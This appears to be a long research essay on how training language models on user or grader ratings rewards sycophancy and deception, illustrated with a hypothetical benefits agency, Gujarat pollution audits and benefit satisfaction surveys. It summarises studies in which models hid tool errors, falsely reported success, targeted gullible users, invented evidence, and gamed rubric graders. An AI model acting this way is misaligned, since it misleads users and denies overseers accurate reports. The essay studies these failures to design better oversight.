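Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had every chatbot reply rewritten to sound warmer without changing its content, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warmer models questions with known answers about subjects such as medicine, trivia and conspiracy theories.

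| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The training itself doesn't seem to have caused the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, their error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem. The preprint (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that simply instructing two of the models to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently.

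The models in this experiment became less accurate through imitation alone, without any ratings. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that much of the sycophancy in open models is present before preference training begins. The experiment also suggests that ratings could do damage indirectly. Users might reward a friendly tone without wanting false answers, as Meta's users seem to have done with heart reactions, and training the model to be friendlier could make it less willing to correct them.

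An agency that used procedural ratings to train its AI to write kinder letters would therefore need to check that the decisions had not changed. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which is somewhat reassuring. But they did worst in cases more like that of an upset claimant who wrongly believes that a debt reduces their savings total.

The result may depend on what the researchers counted as warmth. Their rewritten replies contained more empathy, informality and validating language, and validation is already close to agreement. Training on replies that were sympathetic but openly corrected the user might have reduced accuracy less.

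### Penalising sycophancy directly

OpenAI took a more direct approach with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored responses for sycophancy, using conversations that resembled real ones, and made the score part of the training reward. Like the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed, this acts during training rather than relying on a later test to detect sycophancy.

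On OpenAI's test with fixed prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o did among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

That is a large improvement, but OpenAI does not define a sycophantic response in its discussion of these results. If it used the same scoring method in training and testing, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to avoid what that method penalizes, much as the GPT-4o update did well on the thumbs ratings it had trained on. The figures date from August 2025, so they do not cover OpenAI's later models.

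OpenAI still used people's preferences in GPT-5, partly to train a router that sends each question to the fast model or the reasoning model. The router learns from how often users prefer each response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. Biased preferences can do only limited damage here because the router chooses which model answers, not what the answer is. It could still learn to send awkward questions to the more agreeable model, though the two differed little in agreeableness by OpenAI's scores.

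OpenAI relied more on outside expertise for responses to users in distress. In October 2025, it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Such experts can recognise when a reply reinforces a delusion, even if the user might rate it highly.

Companies may also face complaints from users if they make a model less agreeable. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how strongly some users had become attached to earlier models. They may have missed a familiar personality more than the flattery, but a company that watches its usage figures would see the same complaints either way. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will fix sycophancy and suggest that regulators could require audits for it before a model is released. An audit would not depend on what users like, but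 it would have to check more than a model's average behavior, since a model could pass while flattering only the users who are easiest to persuade.

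## Models that learned to influence the rater instead of improving the decision

A model can improve its rating from Helen without paying her. She rates what she believes has happened, so a model that tells her the claim is "on hold" may get a higher rating than one that tells her it has failed, at least until she notices no money has arrived. The model could also talk her out of wanting the benefit, or write honestly to most claimants and mislead only the trusting ones. None of this is capitulation, because Helen still gets nothing. An agency that looked only for wrongful grants would miss it.

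### Raters who see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI assistant that installs software for a user. When the installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message. A user who sees no error can't be sure whether the installation worked, and if users assume it did, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

Their general result follows from a simple identity:

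$$G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

$G$ is the true value of what the AI did, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value the rater infers from what they can see. $E^{+}$ is how much the rater overestimates the true value, and $E^{-}$ is how much they underestimate it. Training on ratings maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. If it produces a policy with a lower true value than the best one available, the rater must, on average, overestimate that policy more or underestimate it less than the best one.

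Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a policy leads raters to overestimate it more. They call it "overjustification" when a policy gives up some true value so that raters stop underestimating it, as a caseworker might by spending an hour documenting a five-minute decision.

The raters in this theory want the right outcome and lack only information. Helen lacks information too, but she also wants the money, and either can make her ratings wrong.

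### An assistant trained by simulated users

The best-known experiments on this problem date from 2024 and used models that are now far behind the best. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ratings and repeated the process. Their training method uses single responses marked good or bad, so it suits feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

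The simulated users discussed personal problems, asked for advice about risky choices, asked political questions or tried to book travel. The booking conversations most resemble an adverse decision, because the assistant had bad news to deliver. Its booking tool returned an error the user could not see, and users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error.

After only a few rounds of training, the assistant mostly stopped mentioning the error. Sometimes it told users the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether they should travel at all, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. In the other settings, it also learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful plans and agree with extreme opinions.

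In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the conversations about personal problems with mostly sensible users. Only 2% rated harmful encouragement highly, and the model saw notes suggesting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes distinguished those users in some other way.

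The formula from the benefits example helps to explain why a small minority of easily misled users is enough. Training reweights the possible responses to each prompt separately, so the share of such users does not appear in the formula. In practice a model needs enough examples to learn to recognise them, and here 2% was enough. A benefits system would have plenty of information to recognise them, since it reads each claimant's file. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are less exposed to this, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

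Such targeting is also hard to detect. If a benefits system misled 2% of claimants, an inspector who read 100 letters at random would have a 13% chance of seeing no misleading ones. In the experiment, scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed even when every user had rewarded bad behaviour, and they did not change at all when only 2% of users had.

### Fixes that moved the problem

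Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the model's scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. They tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely reporting success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise. In the conversations about politics and personal problems, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline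 ones that got through.

This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to block bad tactics one at a time. Hiding the error still led to higher ratings, and the filter only changed which ways of hiding it could earn a reward.

### Wrong answers that convinced impartial evaluators

Williams and colleagues' simulated users wanted particular answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real evaluators who had no such preference and earned more for judging correctly.

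Researchers compared models before and after training them with a reward meant to imitate human judgment. In a reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but the evaluators approved their work more often.

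| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with selected or invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to try.

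A later attempt to replicate the study casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious flaws in the code. They still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated users.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model in the reading task was not given the passage. The model in training was given only a short extract, which lacked the information needed for about 87% of the questions. The reward model could not identify the right answers, and the model in training usually couldn't either, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

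Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two versions. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

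Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check everything. That is true of many evaluators, but the original paper did not mention this limit on the reward model. The paper's figures are now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, though they are better evidence about training with a judge who cannot check the facts.

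Some claimants are in that position. Helen can compare her savings with the £16,000 limit, but a claimant the agency refuses because of a fraud score can judge little more than whether the letter sounds reasonable. Giving that claimant all the facts would help less than giving the reward model the passage did, because the claimant would still want the money.

### Later results with shopping assistants and adverts

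In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping assistant that could see product details while the customer could see only prices. Training the assistant for immediate customer satisfaction made it much more likely to claim that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. Such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the details showed that the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the details were missing.

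After training, the model still seemed able to identify the facts. When Liang and colleagues questioned it separately, its answers matched the product details much better than its claims to customers did. True but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, became more common after training and did nearly twice as much damage to customers' choices. A refusal letter could also mislead without containing a false sentence.

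*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar result with simulated audiences. Models trained to win over customers increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even when they were explicitly told to remain truthful.

### Customers who thanked the agent for failing

A rating can reward failure even when the model does nothing to influence the rater. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that learned each night from the day's work. The models served simulated airline and retail customers in τ²-bench, a test in which an agent changes bookings and orders under a company's rules. The customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the model had made the right change.

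A separate model read the end of each conversation and accepted the conversation as a lesson only if the customer had given a clear verdict on the result, so thanks for trying did not count. Each agent served 30 customers a day for 30 days, and Kongsilp ran each set-up three times.

Only 20% of the accepted conversations were real successes. In the other 80%, the agent failed and the customer thanked it. In one, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent did not complete the task, and the customer replied that this was all they needed. These customers were sincerely grateful, and the model reading their replies had interpreted them correctly.

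The larger agent's success rate on separate test tasks fell from 23% to 4% after it learned from thanks. A version that learned only from real successes also fell, to 13%, so the thanks were not the only cause. With three runs of each, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The contrast was clearer on airline tasks, where the agent scored 35% after learning from real successes and 2% after learning from thanks. The smaller agent changed less, perhaps because it accepted fewer conversations.

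Before any training, airline customers gave clear approval after 6% of the tasks the agent had done correctly and 30% of those it had failed. In some of the airline tasks the right answer was to refuse, and in some failures the agent had broken a company rule. So customers may have been thanking the agent for granting requests it should have refused, and withholding thanks when it correctly refused. This is a guess, because Kongsilp did not count refusals separately and the baseline conversations contained only 34 clear approvals across all subjects.

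Kongsilp also ran a shopping experiment in which the simulated customers did know whether the purchase was right. An early version of the model that read their replies counted polite goodbyes as approval, and three of five agents almost stopped completing purchases after learning from those goodbyes on the first night. For two weeks, four of five agents trained with a stricter version performed close to the level of agents that learned from real outcomes, but they later declined. Reading replies more carefully helped when customers knew the result, but it could not supply information that the airline and retail customers never had.

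### How far simulated users resemble people

Simulated customers may be too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, using an earlier version of the same test. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, while the people used them in 15%. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers also tended to rate the service more favourably than the people did.

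*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also supports this caution, reporting that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The same problem can affect training, because developers who train assistants on simulated users still mostly rely on models playing the user, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

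But Zhou and colleagues' participants often missed failures too, judging 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successes. Some of those judgments may have been right, since the check has known errors and can reject a valid solution. Even so, Kongsilp's main finding does not seem to depend on simulated politeness alone.

The participants were better at recognising refusals, because the survey let them report that the agent had not completed the task "due to a policy issue, which the agent clearly explained". Of the conversations they marked this way, 81% passed the database check. An agency could offer claimants the same option instead of just a thumbs-down. But the participants were acting out a request and lost nothing when the agent refused it.

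Williams and colleagues designed some of their simulated users to reward harmful replies, so their experiment shows what training does when such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Anthropic's data suggest that some real users do reward harmful replies, since people who had adopted a false belief from Claude rated those conversations unusually highly.

The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models are right more often, so they may have less to gain from misleading people, but they may also be better at identifying whom they can mislead. Williams and colleagues found the same harmful behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

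### What a better rating for a refusal can mean

Adding a third kind of response to the benefits example shows how this affects the remedies for capitulation. Suppose the original model wrongly grants 10% of ineligible claims, clearly refuses 85%, and answers the other 5% with a refusal so vague that it reads like a delay. As before, claimants prefer a grant to a clear refusal in 80% of pairs, and they also prefer the vague refusal to the clear one in 75%. The figures below are for training at $\beta = 2$, with and without the penalty that keeps wrongful grants at their original rate.

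| Response to ineligible claims | Original model | Trained on ratings | Trained on ratings with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful grant | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| Clear refusal | 85% | 29% | 59% |
| Vague refusal | 5% | 16% | 31% |

The penalty prevents the extra wrongful grants but doubles the share of vague letters, because more claimants now receive refusals and they still rate vague refusals higher. An agency that measured only wrongful grants would wrongly think it had solved the problem.

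Suppose instead that the 5% were unusually helpful letters, which gave the savings figure and explained how to appeal, and that claimants preferred them by the same margin. Every number in the table would be the same, but the agency would want this result. It cannot tell from the ratings alone whether claimants preferred vague letters or helpful ones. Correcting the ratings for the outcome doesn't help, because both kinds of letter are refusals and receive the same correction.

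The agency could learn more by asking claimants what they understood. If Helen gives a letter five stars but believes that her first payment is on its way, the letter has misled her. Staff could ask her whether the agency refused her claim, why, and whether she can appeal, then compare her answers with the case file. Wanting the money gives her little reason to answer wrongly.

These questions would not expose a false but believable reason in a letter if the same model had also written that reason into the file. Someone would have to compare the letter with the original evidence, and even an impartial person could still miss it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no stake in the answers and could read the passage, but with three minutes per question they accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

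## Pollution auditors in Gujarat paid by the factories they inspected

Unlike Wen and colleagues' evaluators, pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat could find the right answer. They had the training and equipment to measure a factory's chimney emissions, but the factory chose and paid them.

### How factories got good readings

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. At the factories discussed here, a private audit firm visits in three seasons each year, samples the waste water and boiler gases, and reports the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A bad reading can be a costly decision against the factory. In the year before the experiment, the board had water or power cut off at about one factory in ten.

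The system had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that factories could shop around for a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

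A factory could get this result just by rehiring auditors whose reports it liked, without bribing anyone. Similarly, training on ratings makes a model more likely to give the kinds of response that raters liked.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half for a new scheme, which ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. The new scheme had four parts:

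- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same spot and without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited the factories themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

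Near the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with true pollution under both arrangements.

| | Factory hires the auditor | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
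| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The particles are soot and dust from boilers, and the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At factories that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of particle readings as over the limit, while the colleges reported 59%.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the repeat readings did not. Both would have clustered there if factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level most of them already met. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors did, possibly because an auditor who writes down a safe number without measuring can make a clean factory look dirtier than it is.

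Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement either. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements. Using data from both years, Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories in the new scheme.

### What the factories did

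About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new scheme. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

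The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This makes sense because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit.

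The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few extremely high readings at factories outside the scheme account for much of it, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were real, since the same factories had long records of violations.

### Which parts of the scheme mattered

Every factory in the new scheme got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally and repeating their measurements. There were too few factories to test each change alone.

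Pay for accuracy started a year after the rest of the scheme, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the new scheme had been falling as factories cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. The other group had no such jump. This suggests the bonuses improved accuracy, but something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence on repeat measurements is even more tentative. When the colleges began visiting factories outside the scheme, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at those factories.

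Higher pay probably didn't work just by giving the audit firms more money, since firms that worked under both arrangements had that money for all their work and were still less honest where the factory hired them. Duflo and colleagues think that higher pay, checks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor could pocket the higher fee if nobody checked the work, and a factory could still look for someone lenient if auditors weren't assigned at random. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't establish it.

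Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, but four years later it still had nobody repeating measurements at the factories. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or pressure from existing auditors. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Their provisions on assignment, fees and conduct do not mention random rechecks. The experiment cannot show how well this cheaper version works, because every factory in it that had random assignment also had rechecks.

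### Training an AI on random rechecks

In the benefits agency, claimants whose ratings train the model are in the position of factories that choose their own auditors. The equivalent reform is to have someone the decision does not affect provide the reward and recheck a random sample of grants as well as denials.

The agency doesn't need to recheck every decision used in training. Say it rechecks each one with probability $p$, gives a reward of $1/p$ if the decision was correct, and gives nothing otherwise. The average reward is then

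$$p \times \frac{1}{p} \times P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{correct})$$

which is what the model would earn if someone checked everything. At $p = 0.05$, each correct decision in the sample earns 20 points. Training is noisier but pushes in the same direction.

To see what the rechecks find, scale the agency up to 20,000 claims a year with the same error rates as before. The model wrongly grants 800 claims and wrongly denies 1,200. Claimants send 4,680 thumbs-down ratings, of which 1,080 are for wrongful denials and none for wrongful grants. A random 5% of all decisions is 1,000 cases, and on average they look like this:

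| | Rechecked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 580 | 40 |
| Denials | 420 | 60 |

The agency has found only 40 of the 800 wrongful grants, but it now knows that about 7% of its grants are wrong. Allowing for chance, it can estimate that it makes between 560 and 1,040 wrongful grants a year, which it could never have done from complaints.

The next year, the agency trains on ratings at $\beta = 1$. Thumbs-down ratings fall by about a third, to roughly 3,060, but wrongful grants in the random sample rise from 40 to about 123.

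The agency should still investigate complaints so that it can pay the people it wrongly refused. But if it also trains on the errors found that way, most wrongful denials will lower the model's reward, while only one in twenty wrongful grants will. This is the same imbalance that made Prendergast's officials give in. The agency could correct it by counting each wrongful grant in the sample about 20 times as heavily, or by using complaints only to correct individual cases. Appeals produce a ruling as well as a complaint, but they also miss wrongful grants, because nobody appeals against a grant.

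In Gujarat, the colleges took their own pollution samples rather than only rereading the auditor's report. Someone rechecking a claim similarly needs the bank records, not just the model's summary. The first-year auditors faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy, and may have been more careful because they expected one. In training, however, rechecks change the model only if their results affect its reward. About 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty ones outside the scheme were among them. A sample of decisions would similarly miss claims where the model keeps asking for documents instead of deciding, so the sample should include claims left open.

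American unemployment insurance already has a programme much like this. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that trained investigators reconstruct samples of paid and denied claims and identify who caused each error. States draw the samples every week. The department's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes how they sample denials separately by ground for refusal, so that rare grounds get sampled as well as common ones. An AI developer could copy this to make sure rare kinds of refusal get checked. *Workers Denied* (2025), by NELP, a group that campaigns for workers, notes that states must take part. State agencies sample their own decisions, so the checks are probably less independent than those done by Gujarat's colleges.

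Random rechecks can support both kinds of correct denial, because the checker doesn't need the recipient's approval, either at the time or later. But they require a right answer that someone can find. In Gujarat the right answer was a concentration of soot, which two teams could measure with the same instruments and compare. If a user asks a chatbot who was at fault in a quarrel, a recheck provides only another opinion, even if the checker is impartial.

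### Grading by written rules

Training a language model can involve far more responses than experts could read, so developers often have another language model grade them. The developers write a rubric, a list of rules for judging responses to a particular prompt, and the grader's score becomes the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls this a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, an earlier method that used one set of general principles for every task.

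For Helen's claim, the rules might be to add up all her accounts, leave out personal injury compensation received in the past year, refuse the claim if the total is over £16,000, and state the total in the letter. Written rules are a promising source of feedback for denials that protect others, because the grader does not need the money and the rules can protect taxpayers as well as claimants.

A grader with nothing at stake can still be biased, though. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models its score as

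$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

This is nearly the equation that Wang and colleagues used for people's ratings, with $r_{\text{true}}$ for quality and $\epsilon$ for noise. Here the bias, $B$, includes a preference for long answers, for agreement with the user, and for responses that claim to be good. Over-optimisation raises $B$ instead of quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which models fooled the grader by writing long evaluations of themselves. A refusal letter might gain points by saying that the system had carefully considered every circumstance.

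*Rubric Dropout* tested this with models trained on medical and science rubrics. A stronger judge also graded their answers to other questions, and its scores showed that the models were learning to satisfy the training grader without writing better answers. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model cannot rely on the same weaknesses throughout. Leaving out 30–50% of the rules worked best. If a benefits agency used this method, a friendly letter granting Helen's claim could outscore a refusal in steps that left out the savings limit, so that rule should probably always stay in.

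### Mistakes in the rules

If whoever wrote the rules forgot the exemption for compensation, the model would refuse eligible people and the grader would give it full marks. An angry claimant's rating could then be better evidence than the grader's score. Having an expert recheck the decision would also do little good if the expert had only the same faulty rules.

Before training begins, *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a model trying to exploit the rules, then repairs the rules to catch the bad responses this exposes. That should help with loopholes, but it seems less likely to reveal a forgotten exemption, since the wrongful refusals would look good to anyone who didn't know the law.

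Graders can also misread sound rules. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster systems built to make decisions, and found that both tended to make the same mistakes. This was possibly because both read rules too literally, but the data could not separate this from other causes, such as unwritten conventions that human raters follow. Telling the language models to pay attention to scope and negation did not solve the problem.

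### Mistakes that the grader and the model share

A grader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when both models were accurate, and when they shared a developer or basic design. If an agency bought the best model available and had a closely related model grade it, the two would be likely to share mistakes.

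Suppose the grader misses 10% of wrongful grants in general. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, it catches 36 of the 40 wrongful grants in the original thousand claims. If it misses half of the model's mistakes, perhaps because both misapply the same exemption, it catches only 20. The agency would see fewer disagreements in the second case and might conclude that the model was doing better.

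Training makes this harder to notice because it removes the errors that the grader catches and leaves the ones it misses. The model and the grader may then agree on almost everything while both are wrong about the same claims.

Adding more graders helps less than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors can make a consensus look stronger than it is, and that more accurate judges' mistakes are not necessarily more independent. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that measuring this correlation usually requires the right answers, which developers lack once a system is in use. Its detector, trained on the internal activity of two models, ranks the claims they both accept by how likely each is to be a shared error. The benefits agency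 could also use its random rechecks to look for shared errors, as long as the people doing them decide each case before seeing the grader's score.

### The cost of expert checks

Experts who can do the rechecks are expensive. If a proper recheck takes two hours, including getting records from the bank, 1,000 rechecks a year would occupy slightly more than one full-time expert. Checking all 20,000 decisions would take more than twenty. It makes sense for the automated grader to score every response in training and for experts to recheck a random sample, correcting the rules when they find a fault. Finding rare errors requires a larger sample. If only one grant in 1,000 were wrong, there would be a better than even chance that none of the agency's 580 rechecked grants was wrong.

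Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per factory, including some of the factories' cleanup spending, and brought benefits worth $7,300. The benefits went mostly to people who breathed the air or used the water, while the board would have had to find the money and staff for the rechecks. An AI developer may also be tempted to save on rechecks, since the people who benefit when a wrongful grant is caught are rarely its customers.

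## Benefit claimants, appeals and the cost of ignoring complaints

Agencies that pay benefits already collect ratings from people they have refused. Most publish a single satisfaction figure, but official surveys in the United States and Britain have sometimes split the ratings by whether the claim succeeded. Refused claimants were much less satisfied than successful ones, though most still approved of the service.

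### Satisfaction after an award and after a refusal

The US Social Security Administration decides claims for disability benefits. When it surveyed applicants by telephone in 2005, 95% of those awarded benefits and 70% of those denied them rated its service good, very good or excellent. Denied applicants were six times as likely to give a rating below good.

An overall figure would hide this gap and depend on how many people the agency refused. At those rates, an agency that awarded 40% of claims would score 80% overall, while one that awarded 60% would score 85% for the same service. From 2008 to 2018 the agency surveyed the two groups separately. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Data for Customer Service Satisfaction* describes postal surveys of about 10,000 people who were awarded benefits and 10,000 who were denied them, and larger surveys after appeal hearings.

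Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) commissioned a telephone survey of 7,022 benefit claimants in 2012. *DWP claimant service and experience survey 2012* (Howat, Norden and Romanou, 2013) gives separate results for people refused Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance, a similar benefit for older people.

| Result of the claim | People interviewed | Very satisfied | Fairly satisfied | Fairly dissatisfied | Very dissatisfied |
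|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded DLA | 1,074 | 35% | 51% | 7% | 6% |
| Awarded AA | 401 | 55% | 36% | 3% | 2% |
| Refused either | 380 | 18% | 43% | 16% | 18% |

Satisfaction was 25 percentage points lower among refused claimants than among people awarded DLA, the same gap as in the American survey, and 30 points lower than among people awarded AA. About a third of refused claimants were dissatisfied, whereas in the worked example half of the people correctly refused pressed thumbs-down. But the claimants were rating the whole service, and someone can think well of the staff and still be furious about the decision.

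The gap doesn't isolate outcome-induced bias, because nobody checked whether the decisions were right. Some of those 380 people probably deserved the benefit and had good reason to be dissatisfied. Refused claims may also have taken longer or involved more phone calls.

Claimants seem to mind being refused more than having to follow unwelcome rules. Around the time of the survey, DWP was moving some people onto benefits with stricter conditions. Among people on Jobseeker's Allowance, 89% of those who had moved from Income Support were satisfied, compared with 84% of those who had not changed benefits. Howat and colleagues found no sign that the extra conditions reduced satisfaction, but everyone in this comparison was still receiving money.

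More recent British figures look better but are less informative about refusals. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP Customer Experience Survey, Benefit Customers 2024 to 2025*, 87% of people were satisfied overall. But for new claims for children's disability benefit, the survey included only people whose claims had started, so a parent whose claim the department refused could not lower that part of the score. An AI developer would create the same gap by collecting ratings only from users who complete a task.

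Fear can also push ratings up. *Scandal of positive PIP feedback*, by the claimants' advice group Benefits and Work, examined the private contractors who assess people for two British disability benefits. The contractors had satisfaction targets of 90% and 91%, which the Department for Work and Pensions said they consistently exceeded. But the surveys were not anonymous, and claimants who depend on an assessor may hesitate to criticise that assessor. Benefits and Work also objected that its members' experiences were far worse, though people who join an advice group are more likely than most to have had trouble.

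### What makes a refusal easier to accept

Howat and colleagues looked more closely at the 18% of refused claimants who were very satisfied. Of these, 76% thought DWP had taken a reasonable time to decide, compared with 39% of the other refused claimants. The very satisfied claimants were also more likely to have found the explanation "very clear" (45%, compared with 18% of the others).

Those percentages can be used to estimate how much a clear explanation might raise satisfaction. About 35% of refused claimants who found the explanation very clear were very satisfied, compared with about 13% of the rest. The share among people awarded DLA was also about 35%. But successful claimants who also found DWP clear were probably happier still, so the match doesn't show that a clear letter makes up for losing the money.

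Everyone in this comparison had been refused, so the result can't explain the difference, as it could in the NeurIPS study, where authors' ratings of a reviewer's understanding changed with the verdict. General goodwill might explain it, though. The very satisfied claimants were also more likely to trust DWP to tell them about other benefits (49% compared with 6%), and people who think well of an agency may remember its letters as clearer than they were.

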